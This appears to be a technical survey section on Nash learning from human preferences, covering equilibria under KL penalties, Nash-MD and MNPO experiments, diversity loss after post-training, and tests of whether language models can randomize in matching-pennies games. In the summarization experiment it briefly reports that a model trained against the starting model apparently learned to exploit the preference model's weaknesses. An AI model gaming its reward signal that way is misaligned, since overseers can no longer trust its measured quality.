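A payoff that always finds the majority winner can't match the population's shares under Bradley-Terry, because it gives only the highest-scoring answer. Shi and colleagues' main negative result also covers payoffs that don't always find the majority winner.

They start from a target that gives positive probability to each of n answers, with s_i as the share of answer i. The task is to choose the first player's payoff for every pair of answers so that the target is the only equilibrium policy. Some payoffs do this, but they need information that a developer doesn't have. One uses the shares themselves, which are hard to compute because they require a sum over all possible answers, and another uses n. The theorem therefore assumes that:

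- when both players give the same answer, the payoff is a constant C that depends on neither the target nor n;
- when they give different answers i and j, the payoff is f(s_i/s_j), where f is a smooth function that also depends on neither the target nor n.

The second assumption fits Bradley-Terry, where the percentage who prefer one answer to another depends only on the ratio of their shares. The theorem states that no such payoff makes the target the unique equilibrium policy for every possible target. The proof has five steps:

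1. If a policy that uses every answer is the only equilibrium policy, it must score the same against each answer the rival could give. Otherwise, a slightly different policy would do equally well in the worst case, and the equilibrium would not be unique.
2. Take two rival answers with shares a and b, and shift a little of the target's probability between two other answers. The scores against the two rival answers must stay equal, since the payoff has to work for every target. This implies that the function g(x) = f(x) + x·f'(x) has the property that g(x/a) − g(x/b) is the same for every x.
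3. As x shrinks to zero, this difference vanishes, so it must be zero everywhere, and g is constant.
4. The only functions for which g is constant have the form f(x) = C₂/x + C₃.
5. With this f, the policy scores C₃ + (C + (n − 1)·C₂ − C₃)·s_j against answer j. The score is the same for all answers only if C₃ = C + (n − 1)·C₂. If C₂ is not zero, f depends on n, which the assumptions forbid. If C₂ is zero, every comparison pays C and every policy is an equilibrium.

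Step 3 relies on f being well behaved near zero. The log-odds payoff is not, but a direct calculation covers it. The target's score against answer j includes the term −log s_j, which differs between answers with different shares, so the target fails the test in step 1.

The theorem does not rule out matching entirely. Shi and colleagues note that matching is possible if the payoff may depend on n. They leave open whether a continuous but non-smooth Ψ could achieve it, and what effect adding a penalty term to the game would have. Xiao and colleagues used such a term to obtain matching for reward maximization. The theorem also covers only two players. In Cai and Zheng's game with k + 1 players, the equilibrium for two answers approaches the population's shares as k grows, if identical answers split the win.

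### A check with two and three answers

A payoff can work for one number of answers and fail for another, as the full-win rule for identical answers does. The check below is a hand calculation, not a result from either paper.

With two answers, the equilibrium under this rule matches the population's split, as it did at 51 to 49. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the same f and C to work for every number of answers.

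Suppose there are three answers, a, b and c, with target shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. Under Bradley-Terry, 62.5 percent of people prefer a to b, 71.4 percent prefer a to c, and 60 percent prefer b to c. With the full-win rule, the matched policy wins about 67 percent of comparisons against a rival who gives a, 69 percent against b and 74 percent against c. Because these scores are unequal, the policy can raise its lowest score by giving a more often, and solving for equal scores gives the equilibrium.

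| Answer | Target share | Equilibrium under the full-win rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 56% |
| b | 30% | 31% |
| c | 20% | 13% |

The equilibrium policy wins 71.4 percent against each answer, but the smallest group's answer loses more than a third of its share. No single value for identical answers would make the equilibrium match the population's shares, because a policy with those shares would need a value of 1.11 to score equally against a and b, and 1.45 to score equally against b and c.

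The payoff that depends on n, the number of possible answers, does work in this example. When the players give different answers, the first player receives minus the share of the rival's answer divided by the share of its own, for example −0.6 for a against b. When the answers are identical, it receives n − 1, which is 2. The 50/30/20 policy then scores zero against every answer. If the developer wrongly counted four answers, the equilibrium would be 46, 31 and 23 percent, and larger overcounts would move it closer to an even split. A multiple-choice question has a known n, but for free text n is the number of possible strings, and nobody knows how many of them belong in the count.

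### Arguments for and against matching

Xiao and colleagues argue for matching partly because proportions matter for decisions. A restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish would want to know whether its customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Xiao and colleagues also cite research in which language models often gave more than 99 percent probability to the dominant opinion. Matching is also more stable. If support for A falls from 51 to 49 percent, a matched model's answers shift by two percentage points, while an equilibrium policy without a penalty switches from always A to always B.

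The restaurant manager, however, would do better with a model that states the percentages. A manager who asks a matched model once gets one dish, drawn at random, and can't tell the split from it. Matching gives the right information only to someone who samples many answers, such as a researcher using the model to simulate a survey.

When each user sees only one answer, matching the population's shares pleases fewer people than always giving the majority's answer. If 70 percent of users prefer A, a model that always gives A pleases 70 percent of them. A matched model pleases 58 percent, because it gives A to 70 percent of those who prefer A and B to 30 percent of those who prefer B. Matching raises the share of satisfied users by 30 points in the minority but lowers it by 30 points in the majority, which is the larger group. Someone can reasonably accept this loss for fairness, and random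 dictatorship involves the same tradeoff.

Matching also treats every disagreement between raters as a difference in taste. Trained raters disagreed in more than a fifth of comparisons in the two studies that Xiao and colleagues cite, and some of that disagreement must come from haste, ambiguous prompts or misread answers. A matched model would reproduce those mistakes in proportion to how often raters make them.

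The formula also assigns a share to each string rather than to each recommendation, so an answer's total share depends on how many ways it can be phrased. Suppose 51 percent of people prefer A and 49 percent prefer B, but there are 10 ways to phrase A and 30 ways to phrase B. A model that matches the population's preferences between every pair of strings gives some version of A only 26 percent of the time. Maximal lotteries avoid this, since adding paraphrases of one answer leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. To make the model's shares match people's opinions, a developer would first have to group the answers by meaning.

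The objection is strongest for factual questions. If 80 percent of raters prefer the correct answer to a wrong one, a matched model gives the wrong answer 20 percent of the time, while Nash learning without a penalty always gives the correct one. Matching does better only when most raters are wrong. If 40 percent prefer the correct answer, a matched model gives it 40 percent of the time, and Nash learning without a penalty never does.

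Xiao and colleagues accept this limit and ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or preference. But the regularizer treats all prompts the same way, and they describe no step in their experiments that separates the two kinds. A developer who followed their advice would have to sort the prompts beforehand, and many questions involve both preference and fact. Someone who asks for a good painkiller to take with a particular medicine is asking partly about preference, such as tablets or liquid, and partly about fact, such as which drugs are safe to combine.

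## Models trained towards the equilibrium and the diversity of their outputs

Most of the equilibria worked out so far assume no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers who use Nash learning normally add one, because a preference model is most accurate on text that resembles its training data. The penalty changes the equilibrium and by itself keeps some variety in the model's answers, so variety in a Nash-trained model's answers doesn't necessarily come from the game.

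### The game with a penalty

Munos and colleagues subtract a KL penalty from each player's payoff. If the first player chooses π and the second chooses π', the first receives

P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π', μ)

where μ is the starting model and τ is the weight of the penalty. The second player's penalty counts in the first player's favor, which keeps the game constant-sum.

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Suppose there were two. At each, neither player could gain by switching to the other equilibrium's policy. Adding these conditions cancels the win rates, because the two players' win rates always add up to 1. This leaves the condition that τ times the sum of the KL divergences between the two policies can't be positive, so the policies must be the same.

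A formula for the equilibrium follows from the condition that neither player can gain by shifting a little probability from one answer to another:

π\*(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π\*) / τ)

Reward maximization with the same penalty has a solution of the same form, with the score r(y) in place of the win rate P(y ≻ π\*). But a developer can't evaluate the formula for Nash learning directly, because π\* appears on both sides. An answer's probability depends on its win rate against the equilibrium, and that win rate depends on the probabilities of all the answers.

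As in reward maximization with a penalty, every answer that the starting model can give keeps some probability. The equilibrium is therefore always a mixed strategy, even if 99 percent of people prefer one answer. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can multiply the odds of one answer over another by at most exp(1/τ). Reward maximization has no such limit, because scores can be arbitrarily far apart.

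### The scale of the payoff

The 51 to 49 population shows how much of the variety in a Nash-trained model can come from this limit. The figures in this subsection are hand calculations from the two formulas, except for one example taken from Munos and colleagues. They assume a starting model that gives all the answers equally often.

In reward maximization, the Bradley-Terry scores of A and B differ by log(51/49), or about 0.04. In Nash learning, A's win rate is 0.01 higher than B's whatever mixture the rival plays. In each case, the log-odds of A in the trained model are the gap divided by τ. At τ = 0.01, the model outputs A 98 percent of the time under reward maximization and 73 percent under Nash learning. At τ = 0.1, it outputs A 60 percent of the time under reward maximization and 52.5 percent under Nash learning.

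The difference arises because the two methods measure the same small majority on different scales, one four times as large as the other. With a penalty four times as heavy, reward maximization produces nearly the same model as the other method, as the last two columns show. Circular preferences play no part in the difference, because two answers can't form a cycle.

| Share who prefer A | Reward maximization, τ = 0.1 | Nash learning, τ = 0.1 | Reward maximization, τ = 0.4 |
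|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 59.9% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 98.3% | 73.1% | 73.4% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 98.2% | 99.6% |

The scales diverge for very large majorities, because scores keep rising as the majority grows, while win rates can't exceed 100 percent. Even if everyone preferred A, Nash learning at τ = 0.1 would give B 0.7 percent of the time. Those B answers would come from the starting model, since nobody in this population would want B.

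If the starting model strongly favors the answer that the minority prefers, the model can still mostly give that answer after Nash learning. For example, if the starting model gives A, the majority's answer, only 10 percent of the time, Nash learning at τ = 0.01 raises this to 23 percent, while reward maximization at the same τ raises it to 86 percent. The log-odds payoff that Shi and colleagues studied would remove this difference between the methods.

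Munos and colleagues give an example, also without a cycle, in which reward maximization produces the more varied policy. There are three answers with Bradley-Terry scores of 0, log 9 (about 2.2) and log 2 (about 0.7), and the developer can only choose policies that give the first answer twice as often as the second. A mixture of the first two answers in that ratio has an average score of 0.73, and the third answer scores 0.69, so reward maximization chooses the mixture. But 50.5 percent of people prefer the third answer to one drawn from the mixture, so Nash learning always gives the third. A heavy penalty for moving away from a starting model that gives the first two answers in a 2 to 1 ratio would have a similar effect to this restriction.

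A real cycle in preferences matters only when the penalty is small. The next table shows the results of both methods on the three-group population with circular preferences, at ε = 0.1. The weight for reward maximization is four times as large so that the payoffs are on the same scale.

| Method | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, τ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| Reward maximization, τ = 0.4 | 41.9% | 25.4% | 32.6% |
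| Nash learning, τ = 0.01 | 39.3% | 37.3% | 23.4% |
| Reward maximization, τ = 0.04 | 91.9% | 0.6% | 7.5% |

With the heavier penalty, both methods produce a fairly even mixture, largely because the starting model was even. With the lighter penalty, the Nash-trained model stays close to the no-penalty equilibrium (38.3, 38.3 and 23.3 percent), while the reward-trained model almost always gives y1. An experiment to show the benefit of the game would therefore need a light penalty, matched payoff scales, and prompts on which majority preferences form a cycle.

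### How Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium

The algorithm of Munos and colleagues, Nash-MD, moves the policy towards the penalized equilibrium in repeated steps (MD stands for mirror descent, a general optimization technique). With a learning rate η, each step works as follows:

1. Blend the current policy with the starting model by multiplying π(y)^(1−ητ) by μ(y)^(ητ) for each answer and rescaling the results to sum to 1.
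2. Find each answer's win rate against this blend.
3. Multiply each answer's probability in the blend by exp(η · win rate) and rescale again. The result is the new policy.

In the 51 to 49 population with τ = 0.01, A's log-odds start at 0 and should end at 1. With η = 10, each step closes a tenth of the remaining distance, so the first step raises A's probability from 50 to 52.5 percent, and 22 steps cover about 90 percent of the distance.

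With more answers, the rival in step 2 matters. The blend differs from the current policy, so a constant learning rate would leave the algorithm slightly away from the equilibrium, and the rate has to shrink over time. Munos and colleagues prove that with a suitable schedule, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At τ = 0.008, the value in their experiments, this is 125,000/(T + 1), so the bound stays above 1 for about the first 125,000 exact steps. The theorem shows that Nash-MD converges to the equilibrium, but it gives little idea of how close a real training run gets.

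The theorem concerns the latest policy, while older methods for such games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges. As in fictitious play, a model trained against itself on rock-paper-scissors keeps circling the even mixture. When it favors rock, training raises the probability of paper, then of scissors, and then of rock again.

Without a penalty, the circles get wider. The even mixture wins exactly half the time against any policy, so each exact update of the kind in step 3, with a fixed learning rate, increases the KL divergence between the even mixture and the policy. The average over all rounds can still approach the even mixture, because the model spends comparable amounts of time favoring each throw. The penalty in Nash-MD constantly pulls the policy towards the starting model, which damps the circling.

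This difference affects diversity because the average policy may be well mixed while the latest one, which developers normally deploy, gives a single answer most of the time. Deploying the average instead means keeping every past version, which, as Munos and colleagues point out, takes a lot of storage for large models. Other methods also converge in the last round, including MTPO, an algorithm for conversations with several turns. However, MTPO's speed depends on the probability of the rarest answer in the starting model, which is extremely small for long texts. The bound for Nash-MD doesn't depend on that probability.

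The version for language models, Nash-MD-PG, simplifies the algorithm in several ways. The current model writes one answer to a prompt, and a rival model writes another. A preference model estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. The training step then raises or lowers the first answer's probability according to

P(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y)/μ(y))

The rival is a blend of the current model and the starting model, with a fixed weight β on the starting model. At β = 0 the model plays against itself, and at β = 1 it plays against the starting model. Blending probabilities over whole answers would take too much computation, so the software blends them one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution. Each update also makes a single small adjustment to the model's parameters instead of solving step 3 exactly. The convergence theorem covers none of these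 changes.

### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. On a test set, the preference model agreed with human raters about 78 percent of the time and the reward model about 76 percent. They trained each summarizing model for 10,000 steps, starting from the same model, which had learned to imitate example summaries. For each pair of summarizing models, they used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, to judge which summary was better in 2,000 pairs.

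| Training rival | Win rate against the reward-trained model |
|---|---|
| The model itself (β = 0) | 48.9% |
| Blend, β = 0.125 | 59.8% |
| Blend, β = 0.25 | 51.9% |
| Blend, β = 0.375 | 56.1% |
| Blend, β = 0.5 | 50.1% |
| Blend, β = 0.625 | 43.6% |
| Blend, β = 0.75 | 28.4% |
| The starting model only (β = 1) | 14.8% |

The margin of error is about 2.3 points, so the models with β = 0.25 and β = 0.5 are statistically tied with the reward-trained model. That model was a strong opponent, winning 99 percent of comparisons against the starting model. The model with β = 1 won 94 percent of its comparisons against the starting model but lost badly to the others. Munos and colleagues suggest that it had learned to exploit the preference model's weaknesses in comparisons with the starting model. They also warn that their comparison of the two approaches isn't entirely fair, because it depends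 on the quality of two different models of human preference. They present the experiment as a demonstration that the method works.

They did not measure how varied the summaries were. Their settings suggest no particular advantage for Nash learning in this respect. They chose τ = 0.05 for reward maximization and τ = 0.008 for Nash learning. If the reward model's scores were correctly scaled, these weights would move an even split to 69 percent for the more common preference in a 51 to 49 population under reward maximization, and to a less even 78 percent under Nash learning.

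The win rates also contain a small cycle between models. The reward-trained model beat the self-play model 51.1 to 48.9, the self-play model beat a model that averaged the parameters of past versions 51.2 to 48.8, and the averaged model beat the reward-trained model 51 to 49. All three results are within the margin of error, so the cycle may be due to chance, like those that arise from small panels of raters. The model with β = 0.125 beat all 13 others, so a maximal lottery over the 14 models would always choose it.

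### Several opponents and several reward models

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Wu, Huang and colleagues extended Nash learning to more than two players. They argue that training against one rival at a time makes a model oscillate and represents a varied population poorly. In their method, MNPO, each policy competes against several others under a KL penalty.

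The update that Wu and colleagues analyze multiplies the geometric mean of the opponents' probabilities for an answer by exp(η · w), where w is the answer's average win rate against those opponents. If all the players have the same policy, the update is the same as in a two-player game, however many players there are. Adding players therefore doesn't protect a minority here, although it does in Cai and Zheng's game, where a player wins only if the user prefers their answer to all the others. In the 51 to 49 population, this update keeps raising A's probability. Wu and colleagues say that the update prevents premature collapse because it keeps every probability above zero, but a probability can stay positive and still become too small to matter.

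In practice, the opponents are earlier versions of the same model, and the developer chooses how much weight each one gets. Wu and colleagues trained the open model Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds and used the model from the last round. Their guarantee covers the average of all rounds, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so it gives little assurance about the final model after three.

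The paper's main version of the method takes its preferences from ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each answer a single score and so can't produce cyclic preferences. The training therefore never included a case where the Nash equilibrium has to be mixed, although the paper motivates the method with the circular and varied preferences of real people.

To simulate annotators who disagree, Wu and colleagues ran a second version with three reward models. Each reward model was used to train a separate policy against the other two policies, so a user sees a mixture only if someone builds a system that chooses between the three. Because the players have different payoffs, the game is no longer constant-sum and the convergence guarantee doesn't apply.

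The next table shows results on three benchmarks of open-ended instructions, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. DPO (direct preference optimization) is a common method that trains a policy on Bradley-Terry comparisons without a separate reward model. INPO is an earlier Nash method.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
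| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO with one reward model | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |
| MNPO with three, ArmoRM's policy | 57.6% | 50.9% | 7.52 |
| MNPO with three, Skywork's policy | 56.0% | 50.3% | 7.40 |
| MNPO with three, Athene's policy | 59.6% | 51.2% | 7.07 |

MNPO does better than DPO and INPO on nearly every measure, and its gains on AlpacaEval are larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was at most 0.34 points with this judge. With more reward models, all three policies scored higher on MT-Bench but lower on Arena-Hard than the version with one reward model. Raising the number of players from three to four added only 0.15 points on AlpacaEval.

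Wu and colleagues claim "improved coverage of diverse preference structures" in their abstract, but a single judge's scores can't show whether the models serve people with different tastes. To test this, they could have had each of the three reward models, or better, groups of people who disagree, judge the same answers. They also did not measure output diversity, for example by sampling several answers to one prompt and comparing them.

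### Diversity in research on self-play

A limited literature search found no study that trained one model by Nash learning and another by reward maximization, from the same starting point, and compared the entropy of their answers, their variety of meaning or their number of distinct answers. None of the studies found therefore gives direct experimental support for the claim that Nash learning preserves diversity in real language models.

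The field's priorities partly explain the gap. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* reports that research on self-play has increasingly emphasized convergence, robustness and the role of regularization. Researchers compare the results by win rate, and a model can get a high win rate by giving the same good answer every time. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about common measures of quality in general, including accuracy.

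*RSPO* (2025) compares penalties for moving away from the starting model during self-play, and measures diversity using Self-BLEU on 16 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. A lower score means the answers share fewer short word sequences, so their wording is more varied. A standard KL penalty increased diversity the most and also improved the win rate. In an artificial example with several equally good answers, self-play without a penalty could end up giving only one of them.

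That example agrees with the theory, because any split between tied answers is an equilibrium of the game without a penalty. The diversity that *RSPO* measured came from the choice of penalty, and a reward-trained model can be trained with a KL penalty too. Self-BLEU measures variety of wording, not meaning.

*S-SPPO* (2026) identifies another way self-play can reduce variety. Preference models sometimes judge one of two nearly identical answers to be clearly better, and training then pushes the model towards that wording. Under the penalized formula with τ = 0.008, if two paraphrases start out equally likely, a preference of 51 percent for one of them gives it 78 percent of the probability, and a mistaken estimate of 60 percent gives it more than 99.99 percent. To counter this, *S-SPPO* reduces the preference model's confidence when two answers mean the same thing and keeps the model's internal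 representations of answers apart. The paper lists preserved diversity among the method's benefits, but distinct internal representations are only indirect evidence of varied answers.

### The loss of variety after post-training

Evidence that ordinary training reduces variety is much stronger. Lanchantin and colleagues cite several early studies, including one by Kirk and colleagues first published in 2023, for the finding that RLHF makes a model's outputs substantially less diverse. Later studies have measured the effect in different ways, usually by comparing a model before and after the additional training called post-training.

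Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked whether a model can stand in for a varied group of people. They tested five pairs of open models with 7 billion parameters. In each pair, one model had preference training (with AI feedback in four pairs and human feedback in one) and the other did not. In one task, the model chose the color it most associated with each of 199 words, answering twice for each of 150 simulated people. In the other, it judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. No model came close to human diversity, and the models with preference training were generally less diverse than those without it.

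For the color task, Murthy and colleagues compare variation between individuals with variation between one individual's two answers. People's color associations differ more between individuals, and they treat this as the sign of a population with really different views. A model that plays one mixed strategy doesn't produce this difference, because if all the simulated people draw their answers from the same distribution, two answers from one person differ as much on average as answers from two people. A perfectly mixed equilibrium would therefore look like a population of identical, unsure people, unless the prompt specified whom the model should represent.

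*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that the entropy of a model's answers fell continuously during training. The paper's own method reduced entropy further on tasks where the training signal used a known correct answer, and the paper interprets this as a sign that the model was learning finer distinctions. On such tasks, less variety may simply mean fewer wrong answers.

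*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much post-training reduced the diversity of answers from Llama-3-8B, an open model, by grouping similar answers into clusters. The version without post-training produced 8.13 clusters on average, 3.15 times as many as the post-trained version, which produced about 2.6. The post-trained version's average score from a reward model was 5.95 times as high. These differences reflect every stage of post-training, including the imitation of example answers, so they don't show how much of the lost diversity comes from reward maximization.

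The loss of diversity also depends on what researchers measure. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the arguments five models gave for particular values before and after alignment, measuring repetition by how well a compression program could shrink the text. On questions from opinion surveys, diversity was slightly lower or about the same for most models. On everyday dilemmas, it rose slightly for Mistral-7B. The loss was much smaller than earlier work had found for answers to a single query. A model can therefore give similar answers to one prompt each time and still argue for many positions when different prompts ask for them.

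Researchers also disagree about what causes the loss of diversity. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes it to the KL penalty, while Lanchantin and colleagues attribute it to the reward objective and describe the penalty as a partial remedy. Both are partly right, because adding a penalty increases variety compared with training on the scores alone but also preserves the starting model's bias, which can lead to preference collapse. Nash learning inherits this bias because the penalized equilibrium contains the same factor μ(y).

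### Selecting for diversity directly

Lanchantin and colleagues designed a method, DivPO, that makes diversity part of the training data instead of relying on a penalty or an equilibrium. DPO typically learns from the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring of several sampled answers. DivPO changes how the developer picks the pair:

1. The model writes a pool of answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
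2. The developer sets a threshold ρ. Answers whose scores lie within ρ percent of the range from the top form the good group, and those within ρ percent from the bottom form the bad group.
3. The most unusual answer in the good group becomes the preferred one, and the most common answer in the bad group becomes the rejected one.
4. The model trains on these pairs with the usual DPO formula.

When ρ = 0, this is ordinary DPO. A developer can define "unusual" as improbable according to the model, containing rare words, or most different from the rest according to another language model.

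In one experiment, the prompt asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named the person Astrid more than 10 percent of the time. Raising the temperature didn't solve the problem, because quality fell sharply. Lanchantin and colleagues measured diversity by drawing 10,000 answers from each trained model and dividing the number of unique names, cities and occupations by the number of valid answers. Answers from the DivPO model were up to 30 percent more diverse than the original model's and up to 45.6 percent more diverse than the DPO model's, with similar or better quality. In a second task, the model wrote five keywords for a story, and the abstract reports a 74.6 percent increase in diversity.

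DPO reduced diversity more when it trained online, on answers the current model had just written. As the model's answers become more alike, so do the examples it learns from. Nash learning methods that train a model against its own recent answers could lose diversity in the same way, particularly if the preference model favors one wording too confidently. None of the experiments on Nash-trained models described above tested for this.

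DivPO measures and improves variety without regard to how many people want each answer. In the persona task, every correctly formatted answer received the same reward during training, so the reward reflected no disagreement between people. DivPO's stated goal is to give all high-scoring answers similar probabilities, so an answer that 10 percent of people prefer should be about as likely as one that 90 percent prefer if both score high enough.

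For the 51 to 49 population, the outcome depends on which other answers are in the pool. DivPO defines the good and bad groups relative to the range of scores. If the pool contains only A and B, whose scores differ by 0.04, then at ρ = 10 percent the good group contains only A and the bad group only B, and DivPO trains the model to give A, as DPO would. If the pool also contains a nonsensical answer that scores 5 points lower, A and B both fall into the good group. The developer then prefers whichever of them is rarer, and training pushes the model towards an even split, which makes the 49 percent who prefer B more likely to see it.

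## Tests of whether language models can randomize

A model trained towards a mixed equilibrium stores the mixture in its output probabilities. The sampling software supplies the randomness, and the prompt does not have to mention probabilities.

A model faces a different task when a user asks it to flip a coin, or when it plays a game in which predictable players lose. It must work out the right distribution from the prompt and match it with its output probabilities. In several experiments from 2026, most models did this badly without help from a random number generator.

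### Asymmetric matching pennies

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Joshua Foster of Ivey Business School had six language models play asymmetric matching pennies, a game that Goeree and Holt studied with human subjects in 2001. Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row mostly wants the choices to match, and Column wants them to differ. The first prize in each cell is Row's and the second is Column's.

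| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k·u, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

The base prize u was $10, $100 or $1,000, and the multiplier k was 2, 4 or 8. The dollar amounts were hypothetical.

If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns q·k·u + (1 − q)·u from Top and q·u + (1 − q)·2u from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/k. If Column played Left more often than this, Row would always play Top, and Column would do better by switching to Right. If Column played Left less often, Row would always play Bottom, and Column would do better by switching to Left. Column therefore plays Left half the time at k = 2 and 12.5 percent of the time at k = 8, although Column's prizes don't depend on k.

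The same calculation for Column gives p, the probability that Row plays Top. Column earns p·u + (1 − p)·2u from Left and p·2u + (1 − p)·u from Right, so p = 1/2 for every k. Raising Row's prize for Top doesn't change how often Row should play Top, because each player's mixture has to keep the opponent indifferent and so depends on the opponent's payoffs. Similarly, under the margin rule for three-answer cycles, an answer's probability depends on the margin between the other two answers.

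This makes the game a useful test, because a model that considers only its own prizes will play Top more often as k rises, while a model that plays the equilibrium will not.

### How the models played

Three of the models were open-weight (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The open-weight models played in two ways, answering immediately with one letter or writing out their reasoning first. The commercial models always reasoned first. The prompt listed the prizes, called the opponent "another participant" and didn't mention equilibrium or randomizing. Each decision took place in a new conversation.

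Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt to separate strategy from presentation. The versions used three pairs of letters as action names and varied which letter stood for which action and which action came first. Each open-weight model answered each version 40 times, for 8,640 decisions per condition, and each commercial model answered 10 times, for 2,160. In another condition, the models could request random numbers between 0 and 1 from a tool and decide how to use them.

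The table shows the results at k = 8 for models that reasoned first.

| Model | Row plays Top, no tool | Row plays Top, with tool | Column plays Left, no tool | Column plays Left, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 16.7% | 10.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
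| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 14.7% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 73.7% | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 46.9% | 30.6% |

When playing as Row without the tool, every model chose Top at least 95 percent of the time. In a game with the same payoff ratios, 96 percent of Goeree and Holt's subjects also chose Top. Increasing the base prize tenfold changed each model's average share by at most 4.4 points.

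Haiku and Gemma 4 look close to equilibrium as Column, but their shares of Left barely changed between k = 4 and k = 8, when they should have halved. The models' written reasoning helps explain this. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies, and in all 48 from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Haiku, the model worked out the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. When models chose Right as Column, they often cited its larger equilibrium probability. When they chose Left, they argued that both actions earned the same and broke the tie by the two players' combined earnings.

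At k = 2, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each action half the time. Gemma 4's choices as Row split exactly 50 to 50 when pooled over all prompts, but only because the model chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies, and each action came first in half of the prompts. Someone auditing a model for diversity could likewise mistake a policy that is deterministic on every prompt for a mixed one by pooling answers to differently worded prompts.

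Immediate answers had other biases. Gemma 4 chose the first-listed action 78 percent of the time. Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 percentage points less often when its name was J than when it was F, and Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when its name was Z than when it was W. Higher temperatures pushed choices towards an even split, which is the equilibrium for Row but not for Column when k is above 2.

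The random-number tool helped only the models that used it. Haiku requested a random number in nearly every decision, and its average distance from the equilibrium shares fell from 17.3 points to 2.2, about the distance that chance alone would produce. Gemma 4 requested one in 98 percent of decisions at k = 2, but in only 7 percent at k = 4 and k = 8, where one action seemed better.

To measure how much an opponent could gain from a model's predictability, Foster chose the opponent's best action using half of the replies to each prompt and tested it on the other half. Without the tool, this opponent earned 16 to 56 percent more than its equilibrium payoff, depending on the model. With the tool, the gain was 4 to 14 percent against four of the models and statistically indistinguishable from zero against Haiku and Luna.

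### Following a stated distribution

A player can fail at this game by choosing the wrong mixture or by failing to carry out the right one. Foster's task with stated probabilities, the source of the earlier results on temperature, tests only for the second failure. It has no opponent or prizes. The prompt names one of two letters and gives the probability of choosing it, which takes nine values from 1 to 99 percent.

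| Model, with reasoning | Share of the named letter at 50%, when listed first | Share at 50%, when listed second | Average error, no tool | Average error, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 58% | 16.8 points | 2.1 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 77% | 92% | 18.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35% | 67% | 15.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 4 | 45% | 95% | 17.6 points | 0.9 points |
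| Qwen3.8 | 75% | 78% | 18.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 84% | 95% | 18.7 points | 1.0 points |

Because the samples are finite, even a perfect randomizer would have an average error of about 2.5 points at the sample size used for the commercial models and 1.3 at the size used for the open-weight ones. With the tool, all six models came close to these levels. Without it, four of them chose the likelier letter every time the probabilities were unequal, and the other two did so almost every time. Always choosing the likelier letter produces an average error of 15.4 points, even if the model splits a 50 percent target perfectly.

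Qwen3.8's average error rose from 9.1 points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first. A keyword search found that about 65 percent of Gemma 4's replies described the outcome of an imagined random draw, but the model still always chose the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal.

In another version of the task, the models made ten decisions in a row and saw a list of their earlier choices. At a target of 50 percent, five of the six then came within five percentage points of an even split, but they did so by alternating, so an opponent who saw the last choice could usually predict the next one. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent coin flips would produce only about 12 such sequences out of 48.

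Alternation is useful when one user reads several answers. In Cai and Zheng's setting, a pair of answers that always includes both A and B beats two independent draws. But alternation doesn't help people who each start a new conversation, because each of them gets a first draw.

Other studies also find that models randomize much better when they write many samples in one response than when each sample comes from a separate request. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tested 11 models on sampling from a range of statistical distributions. With many samples in one response, the best model passed the statistical test for 40 percent of the distributions, and the median model passed for 7 percent. With separate requests, 10 of the 11 models passed for none. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro could write a long list of uniformly distributed digits,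 but the first number was still biased toward certain values.

### Base models and post-trained models

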